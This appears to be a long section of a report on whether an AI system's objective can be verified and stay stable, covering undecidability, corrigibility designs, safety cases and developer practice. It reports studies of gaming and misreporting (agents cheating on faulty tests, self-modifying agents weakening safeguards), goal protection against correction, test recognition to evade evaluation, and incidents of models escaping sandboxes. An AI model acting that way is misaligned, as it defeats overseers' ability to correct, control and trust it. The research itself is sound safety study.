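
Suppose a system does have a definite objective. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 seems to rule out checking it:

> For any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property.

A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, as with "never gives a harmful answer". Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program has this property. For any program M, one could write a new program that runs M and prints something harmful if M ever stops. The new program is harmless only if M runs for ever, so the checker would also reveal whether M stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

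The argument applies only to programs that might run forever with unlimited memory. A fixed network, such as a transformer limited to short texts, always stops and has only finitely many inputs to check. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at 2ᴸ for an input of L bits, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 bits. The question is therefore decidable for such a network, but checking every input is infeasible.

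Authors who argue that verification is impossible accept this. Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that language models with a fixed context length and finite precision fall outside Rice's theorem, so the relevant obstacle is that verification is NP-hard. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* likewise treats the safety of one fixed finite system as decidable but intractable in the worst case. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws on Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently expressive AI systems must behave in undecidable ways, but a fixed network with bounded inputs is not expressive enough for this argument to apply.

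### Agents with memory and tools

Undecidability arises again when a network becomes part of a larger system. Melo's team describe how a language model that always stops can run inside a loop that may never stop. An agent writes a plan, acts, reads the result and starts again until it decides it has finished. If it can also store notes and run programs, it can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory. Suppose a user tells it to run a script and delete a folder when the script ends. No general method can predict whether such an agent will ever delete the folder, because such a method would solve Turing's halting problem.

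The theorem describes an idealised machine with unlimited memory. Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking, even this question is decidable for them. But a computer with one million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, too many for any checker to go through. In practice, a checker still needs to exploit some structure in the agent or limit what the agent may do.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues against Melo's team that deciding the question for each finite machine separately does not yield a single algorithm for all of them. A theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot supports this. But a regulator approving one system on known hardware doesn't need a guarantee for all possible machines.

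### What the recent theorems assume

Agarwal also argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast, even if P equals NP. The proof assumes that a fast verifier can examine only a limited number of inputs, so a safe system and an unsafe one may agree on all of them. In the main example, a system has one parameter θ and answers 1 whenever its input exceeds θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same answers except on inputs between those two values, so tests on other inputs cannot tell them apart.

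Anyone who can read θ can tell the two apart, and so could a tester who thought to try 0.05. Bound propagation also covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. The theorem is therefore about testing, though the paper presents it as a limit on all verification.

In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) ask how many labelled examples are needed to guarantee, on their own, that a learned function equals the intended one. For certain simple circuits, one gate more than necessary can make that number grow exponentially with the length of the input. Tolerating a small share of errors makes certification easier, but a network that is wrong on 0.1 per cent of all 100-bit inputs still fails on about 10²⁷ of them. These results are a stronger argument against relying on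 tests because they apply to finite systems.

Goldwasser and colleagues constructed undetectable backdoors in 2022, which limit what inspection, as well as testing, can reveal. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) extends the argument to systems whose hidden behaviour survives any efficient alignment procedure that preserves their abilities. These are good reasons to distrust a network from a hostile developer, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such hidden behaviour.

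Most of these results concern the hardest case in a class of systems. Even Großmann, who argues that alignment is not solvable, says that the results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. A regulator can also use a verifier that is sound but incomplete, because if it rejects some safe systems, their developers can change the design and try again.

### Designs that keep the question decidable

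Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts that people have already proved safe, and forcing every system to stop. A counter could end each run after a fixed number of steps. Alternatively, the system could maximise

> U = R(s) − C(t)

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is the better idea. The cost makes a system stop only if the system really maximises U, which is the kind of fact about its objective that people wanted to verify.

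Stopping also does not make the check practical. Melo's team suggest limits of around 2⁸⁰ rather than 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. A computer that checked a billion cases per second would still need about 38 million years to check 2⁸⁰ cases, so a verifier would have to deal with many cases at once.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restricts the objective to make the agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The paper replaces the usual single reward with five, in this order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. It weights them so that no lower priority can outweigh deference.

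Suppose the weights are 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. An agent that acts without waiting for a person's approval sees its deference score fall from 8 to −8, a loss of 16. It could gain at most 13 by acting, with 8 from the truthfulness score, 3 from the reversibility score and 2 from the task, so waiting is always better. If the agent learns the rewards imperfectly or plans badly, the theorem bounds its chance of failure by a constant multiple of those errors.

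Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has modified will ever stop being corrigible. A randomised algorithm can, however, check reasonably fast whether this happens within a limited number of steps. The design avoids the ambiguity of a single learned reward, and the scope of its guarantee is clear. But the proof applies to an agent that at least approximately maximises the weighted sum. Training a network on five rewards may not give it those five objectives, just as training on coins did not give the CoinRun agent the objective of getting coins.

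### What each agenda would need

Formal verification can work on a system without a unique objective, but only if researchers can express the dangerous objectives as behaviour that a verifier can rule out within a bounded run. Researchers could test this by trying to prove that a small agent with a fixed memory never warms the thermometer while the plants freeze, first over ten steps, then twenty, then forty. If proof time doubled with every extra step, limiting the length of runs would help very little.

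To identify an objective, interpretability researchers need to find an internal quantity that drives a system's choices in many settings. Mazeika's team used probes that predict a model's answers to a questionnaire. Researchers could steer the model along the directions those probes found and check whether its decisions as an agent change along with its answers. If only the answers changed, those directions would represent how the model talks about outcomes rather than what it tries to achieve. In CoinRun, researchers could study the network's internals and predict, before anyone moves the coin, whether the agent will go for the coin or the end of the level. This test would be fairer than an auditing game with a planted objective, because ordinary training produced the objective and moving the coin would reveal the right answer.

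Scalable oversight can also cope with an ambiguous objective, as long as training includes situations in which the good and bad candidate objectives lead to different behavior and the judge notices the difference. The CoinRun remedy had to separate only two candidates. Researchers could build games in which five, ten or twenty features coincide with success, and measure how many varied levels an agent needs before it reliably pursues the right one. If that number rose in proportion to the number of features, developers could hope to cover enough situations in training, but if each new feature doubled it, they could never do so for a general-purpose system.

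## Whether a checked objective stays the same

Suppose the grower establishes in January that the controller's objective is to keep the plants warm. In spring, the grower trains the controller further to waste less fuel. By summer, the controller has months of notes on its past decisions and can read the logs of controllers in other greenhouses. In autumn, it helps design its replacement. Any of these changes could make the January finding out of date.

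Further training replaces f, the function that a proof is about. Notes and logs leave f as it was, but they become part of its input and may take it outside X, the set of inputs that the proof covers. For a language model working as an agent,

> next action = f(context)

where f is the network with its current weights, and the context is all the text it receives before acting: instructions, its own earlier steps, stored memories and messages from others. A certificate therefore describes one set of weights in one range of contexts. The replacement controller is a new function, so the old certificate does not cover it.

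### Further training

A narrow change in training can have broad effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts, for example, that it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear after training on secure code. On the usual test questions, it also did not appear after training on the same insecure code when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course.

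Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from bad advice on health, law and car maintenance, and from reinforcement learning. They cite a model with 14 billion parameters that gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent. In a more realistic case, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly malicious, but it did become more deceptive and more prone to sabotage oversight.

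Wang's team explain the effect through personas. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains. Insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious character, so training on it strengthens that character's influence on the model's other answers, such as those about money or medicine. The team compared GPT-4o's sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning and found one for toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less so. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in open-weight models to web texts about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a few persona directions throughout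 the fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. If this is right, an auditor could look for a dangerous disposition before anyone fine-tunes the model.

The explanation is still disputed. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a rival argument, that training produces broad misalignment because the optimiser learns it more easily than the narrow kind. Domingues and colleagues note that the competing accounts rest on different models and data, so nobody can yet test them against each other. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the effect is robust at all. Misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but this was largely an artefact of the length of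 the training responses. After correcting for length, researchers could switch models between aligned and misaligned behaviour repeatedly. That would suggest emergent misalignment is less permanent, but a certificate is no more reliable if the model's behaviour can change so easily.

Repairs can also look more complete than they are. Wang's team found that 120 examples of secure code brought misaligned answers down to 0.1 per cent. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations and asked them standard test questions. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data.

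| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better. GPT-4o's rate with the Python format was then 0.41 per cent, still about ten times the rate without that format. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, presents the bad behaviour as expected during training, for instance by telling the model that it is an evil assistant. Anthropic has used this method to train its own models. Dubiński's inoculated models behaved much better on standard questions, but some misbehaved when a system prompt merely told them to be truth-seeking. Anyone who re-checks a model after fine-tuning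 therefore has to test it in contexts that resemble the new training data.

### Long tasks

An agent's conduct can also change while its weights stay fixed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured what they call goal drift by having language models manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt set a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. For 30 simulated quarters, the agent also received news and emails that favoured the other goal without ever ordering it to switch. The main score was

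> drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal, undisturbed − the same share under pressure

If the agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift is 0.2. Four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 with a plainly worded profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with an emissions goal. A prompt that told them to ignore everything except the goal reduced drift considerably.

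In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its goal even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, with only a slight tendency to keep shares it should have sold. Meaningless filler of the same length produced much less drift, so the length of the text was not the main cause. Agents seemed instead to drift by copying the pattern of their own earlier actions, although the evidence is only suggestive.

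Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the 30-quarter test with models from 2025 and found almost no drift. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In another test, they reversed the goal in the system prompt halfway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, so an agent can also fail by not changing its objective when instructed to.

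Leading models have improved since then, so these rates probably don't apply to them. Arike and colleagues also tested only goals given in a prompt, not goals that a model acquires in training. Trained goals may be more durable, or changes in them may just be harder to detect.

### Memory and summaries

When an agent's history outgrows its context window, the software around it replaces older text with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested what happens to standing rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Seven models never broke the rules while the rules were in context, but after one round of summarising they broke them in 30 per cent of cases. The violation rate was 38 per cent when the summary omitted the rule and zero when it kept it. Summarising affected rules specific to one organisation far more than general safety norms, which models tend to follow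 without being told. Copying the rule back into the context after each summary, which added about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero.

The email agent may have had the same objective throughout, which was to do what its operator asks within the operator's rules, but it had lost one of those rules. A certificate for the network would not reveal this fault, because the fault is in the software that writes the summaries.

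Keeping stored memories can do harm, as can losing them. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as thrift or impatience. In situations where the trait was irrelevant, these memories led the agents to choose worse tool settings in 38 to 83 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 12 per cent with neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke this failure, so it is presumably rarer in ordinary use.

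Some agents rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures and tools. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared such agents with copies that could not change themselves. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. Across all the candidate safety tests the researchers tried, the self-changing agents failed 32 per cent and the copies 24 per cent. On a set of 720 tests, the self-changing agents failed 316 and the copies none, but this exaggerates the difference because the researchers had searched for tests that the self-changing agents would fail and the copies would pass. The changes also raised the share of tasks completed from 36 to 47 per cent.

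### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's context increasingly includes the work of other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed agents not to special-case the tests and to report a task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

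| Situation, all with the model gpt-5.6-luna | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| A new problem in the same conversation, after an accepted cheat | 70% |
| A new problem in the same conversation, after an empty record | 32% |

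Agents didn't need to see an example to start cheating. After reading a single sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. In networks of 256 agents, with no labels and one planted cheater, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but much less once the record had marked a cheat as accepted. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, although that result is still consistent with a cheating rate of up to about 3.5 per cent.

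The weights were fixed, so these agents did not acquire a new objective through training. Vaid suggests that the agents took the label as permission, or that they learned a working method from the record. On either account, gpt-5.6-luna may have aimed all along to get its work accepted, and the record changed only what it treated as allowed or possible. The effect also seems to depend on the context. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated after an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent after an empty record. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

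Therefore, although the experiments are weak evidence that objectives spread from agent to agent, they are strong evidence against certifying agents one at a time. A developer who tested this model on its own would have measured a cheating rate of 7 per cent and deployed it in teams where the rate could exceed 90 per cent.

### Agents that protect their goals

One old argument holds that sufficiently capable systems will keep their objectives stable by themselves. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their goals unless somebody counteracts this tendency, because a system judges a proposed change by its current goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists learning to value checkers, since it would then play less chess. The exceptions include a very poor system,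 which might accept payment to promote somebody's products, and a defeated one, which might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

If Omohundro is right, a certified objective could become more secure as systems improve, but so could a wrong one, because the system would resist correction. The argument applies only to a system that has definite goals, recognises a threat to them and acts to counter it. The agents in SEABench rewrote their own instructions and tools in ways that weakened their safeguards, so they did not reliably protect the rules they had been given. They may not have been capable enough for the argument to apply, or those rules may never have been among their goals.

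### The Löbian obstacle

To preserve its goals, a system also has to identify which successors share them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff took up this problem in a 2013 paper. The paper's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor.

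Suppose agent A acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build agent B, which follows the same rule and also uses T. A cannot list everything B will do, especially if B is cleverer, so it has to reason in general terms:

> B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
> If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
> So every action B takes will be safe.

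The second line looks harmless, but A has to prove it within T. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for statements P that it can already prove. The proof takes four steps:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P".
2. If T proved L, it could also prove that it had done so, and from these two facts it could prove P. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
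3. Now assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combined with step 2, this gives "if T proves L, then P", which is L itself. So T proves L.
4. T can then prove that it has proved L, and P follows.

Let P be "releasing the poison is safe". If A could prove the second line for every action, T would also prove P, and A's proofs would be worthless. This is called the Löbian obstacle. A could use a stronger system that also assumes T is reliable, and could then approve a B that uses T. But B could only approve a successor that uses a weaker system than T, so each generation could prove less than the last.

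Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, offer a partial solution. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. This helps with a trained network only if someone can show that the network is such an agent.

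The obstacle also matters less for outside certification than it may seem. It arises when an agent must trust in advance whatever a successor will prove. A verifier can check a particular successor against a particular specification without that trust, because it examines the successor's function directly. The problem would return if developers let an AI system choose its successors based on its own proofs, and let each successor do the same. For systems that help build new models today, the more immediate risks are probably bad training data and inherited context, as in Menon's handovers.

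### Keeping a certificate valid

The obvious remedy is to verify again after every change, which is manageable for behavioural tests. The benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built has 3,202 test items. Ten responses to each would make about 32,000 responses per version of a model, and two AI judges would give about 64,000 verdicts on them. Repeating every item with 50 different cues from the training data would raise the number of responses to about 1.6 million. A large developer could afford this, but would still have to guess the right cues.

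Proofs take more work to redo when a model changes. For the six small image classifiers in the 2026 verification competition's study, unfinished tasks alone took nearly six days of computing per network, and new weights would mean running everything again. The xv6 proofs were quick to update, but a software update usually leaves most of the code unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can change every weight and therefore every bound.

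Developers could instead freeze the weights. This rules out emergent misalignment, but not goal drift, lost rules or copied cheating, which all occurred in models with fixed weights. *Agent Drift* (2026) makes the same point about strategies that focus on training. For the freeze to be effective, developers would also have to freeze the agent's memory, tools and instructions, and would lose the improvement that SEABench measured.

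Another reply is to verify the update procedure once, instead of checking every updated version. If the first version has the right objective and every permitted update preserves it, all later versions have it too. Blocking the persona directions during fine-tuning is a step towards such a procedure, though it has only been shown to work in one model against one known problem. Small doubts about each update also add up, as they do with a faulty world model. For the objective to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 independent updates, each update must preserve it with a probability of about 99.99 per cent.

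Continuous monitoring can catch some of what the other methods miss. In Wang's experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the usual tests still showed no misalignment. A monitor that read the reasoning of SEABench agents stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worse when the fault was inside a tool, because the agent's reasoning could look harmless. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that existing safety detectors largely miss failures that start in an agent's stored memory. Like online training, monitoring works only once something has started to go wrong.

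### Evidence of stability

A repeated good score would not show that a model's objective had stayed the same, because Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways. Researchers would need tests in which the rival objectives lead to different actions, and would have to choose them before changing the model. They could then put the model through 1, 10 and 100 ordinary rounds of fine-tuning, each with a control model trained on harmless answers to the same prompts. After each stage, they would test the model alone, after long tasks, with its memories summarised, and among agents that cheat. Some of the tests should contain cues from the new training data.

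Interpretability could add a check on whether the mechanism has stayed the same. If a feature representing the plants' temperature controls the burner in January, steering that feature should have the same effect after the spring training. If the controller still behaves well but the feature no longer affects the burner, a different mechanism is now controlling the burner, and the January certificate no longer describes how the controller works.

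The trend across updates would matter more than any single result. If a model passed all of 3,000 independent tests after the first update and again after the hundredth, that would be evidence that its objective is stable under this kind of training. If failures became more common with every tenfold increase in updates, a certificate could cover only a stated number of updates.

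## How much assurance a certificate needs to give

Even a certificate that remains valid after a hundred updates is of limited use until somebody decides how small the remaining chance of failure must be. The grower might accept losing one crop in a hundred winters, but airline passengers would not accept a crash on one flight in a hundred. The agendas disagree partly about this standard. Dalrymple's team count only proofs and sound bounds as strong guarantees, and Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* held that life-critical systems such as airliners require formal mathematical validation. Nanda would combine many imperfect methods, and OpenAI now takes much the same approach to running its models. The two camps often have in mind different systems, whose failures would have different consequences.

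### What clean tests can show

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is where the self-driving car's limit of three failures per million miles came from. To show that a system fails at most once in a million tasks, a developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure. One failure raises the number to about 4.7 million. If the judge notices only half of all failures, the developer needs 6 million tests with no observed failures.

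These numbers are large but not absurd for AI systems. Three million one-hour tasks would take one copy of a model 342 years, but a thousand copies would finish in about four months. Developers already search records on a larger scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An earlier search had missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

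A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the tests are independent and match real use. Suppose the 3 million tests consist of 1,000 scenarios, each reworded 3,000 times, and the system behaves the same way for every wording of a scenario. The developer then has only 1,000 independent trials, and the limit rises from one in a million to three in a thousand. Real use also differs from the tests and keeps changing, as when the grower hung a lamp beside the thermometer.

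A system that can recognise tests makes this much worse. Let r be the share of tests it recognises, and q its failure rate when it believes a situation is real. If it never fails a test it recognises, it fails a fraction (1 − r)q of all tests, so a clean record shows only that

> q ≤ 3/(n(1 − r))

If the system recognises none of 3 million clean tests (r = 0), the limit on q is one in a million. If it recognises 99.9 per cent of them, the limit is one in a thousand, and if it recognises all of them, there is no limit. A cautious system could get the same result by behaving well whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested. The tester doesn't know r, and asking the model may not help, since the internals of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that it sometimes suspected a test without mentioning it.

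A model can also mistake reality for a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers test awareness in its discussion of fixed tests, which OpenAI supplements with monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits.

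### One failure in a billion flights

Engineers require the flight-critical parts of a commercial aircraft to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculates what it would take to show this by testing. A system that only just met the requirement would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. On average, it would take 1.14 million years to see a single failure when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

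Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, also considered ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, the trend suggested that reaching the target would mean fixing 23 more bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing is more feasible for systems that make few decisions. A system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only about 16 months of testing. This might help with an AI system that rarely makes dangerous decisions, if someone can judge equally quickly whether each decision was right.

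Another idea is for separate teams to write three versions of a program and to use the majority output. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the probability that two versions fail together is about one in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, it could be as high as one in a hundred. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, evidently because people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places.

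Later work on software reliability gives no more reason for optimism about testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concluded that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

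These results favour proof, but not decisively. Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can establish whether formal verification outperforms other methods at this level of reliability. The case for it therefore has to rest on reasoning rather than a track record.

### Neural networks in aircraft

Aviation regulators therefore assess software by how it was built rather than by a measured failure rate. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the functions whose failure would be most dangerous need the most thorough checks. A supplement to the standard allows formal proofs to replace some tests.

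A neural network fits this scheme badly, because no particular weight implements a particular requirement. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency instead asks for "learning assurance", in which developers define the conditions the network will operate in, show that the training data represent them, and provide evidence that the network generalises and remains stable there. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not yet more autonomous ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates networks that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service, which pose the problem of expiring certificates.

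Both regulators mainly ask whether a network performs a defined function. That is reasonable for a network that estimates the distance to a runway, because its objective hardly matters if the estimates are good. This approach gives less guidance on a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list the conditions it will operate in.

### An argument with gaps marked

A safety case can combine tests, proofs and other evidence. The developer starts with a claim, such as "the plants will survive the winter", and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The developer then explains why the evidence is sufficient, states the assumptions, and lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the case, such as a lamp beside the thermometer.

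Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote such an argument for a hypothetical system that does research inside an AI company. The danger is sabotage, for example through false results. One copy of the system answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre without outside connections and returns a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The argument rests on four claims:

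| Claim | Evidence a developer might offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies | Further training brings little improvement | A way to rule out exploration hacking, and a theory of whether real training gets there |
| With those strategies, the system is rarely wrong | A proof about the debate rules, and trial debates | Evidence that the arguments are stable and that judges don't share serious biases |
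| It stays rarely wrong in use | Training continues on the questions it receives | A substitute for continued training where one early mistake could be disastrous |
| Rare errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Assurance against new abilities and slow, subtle sabotage |

Buhl's team left the evidence boxes blank for stability and for the claim that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the best strategies, an assumption they call mostly a hunch. They concluded that the argument was not strong with 2025 techniques. The published theorem on prover-estimator debate has since supplied part of the evidence for the second row, but it only assumes stability.

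The fourth claim also depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions per run, one action in 10,000 is an error, and sabotage takes ten errors. If errors are independent, about one run in 9 million will contain ten or more. If the system can save its errors for particular runs, it can make ten in every tenth run at the same error rate. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent such coordination, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

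*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but too little of the practice. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case guides decisions throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have mostly tried to justify a finished model at deployment. The criticism is fair when developers write the case only after training, because by then it is too late to choose a design that would be easier to defend.

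### What developers do now

OpenAI has accepted part of this criticism. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

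OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's current practice, which relies on four layers: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment. Evidence about the model's objective therefore matters most when the model gains this wider access. Before each move to a new stage, a safety review assesses both the model and its safeguards.

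Two incidents tested these layers. In July, a research model used a single internal service both to pass messages between agents that should have had no contact and to reach the internet, so one weakness let it past two barriers. In September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers.

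Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to a written safety case. It makes eight claims about misalignment and attaches rough likelihoods to most of them. One is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is "very unlikely". Four reasons support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models actually received, and the alignment assessment. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion depends on the four reasons not all failing for the same cause. If earlier models had hidden the same problem, for instance, experience with them and the methods developed on them could both be misleading.

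One limitation listed in the report is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its overall rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain. It should be possible to downgrade a certificate in the same way when new evidence arrives.

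METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even so, a review on these terms can check whether an argument is coherent, but not whether the evidence is correct. METR expects different terms in future.

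Buhl and colleagues note that Google DeepMind committed in its February 2025 safety framework to produce safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds. Such a commitment does not specify what evidence about a model's objective would be enough.

### What the rules ask for

OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the EU AI Act's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers loss of control alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. In some cases, OpenAI also assesses whether models it uses only internally might circumvent oversight.

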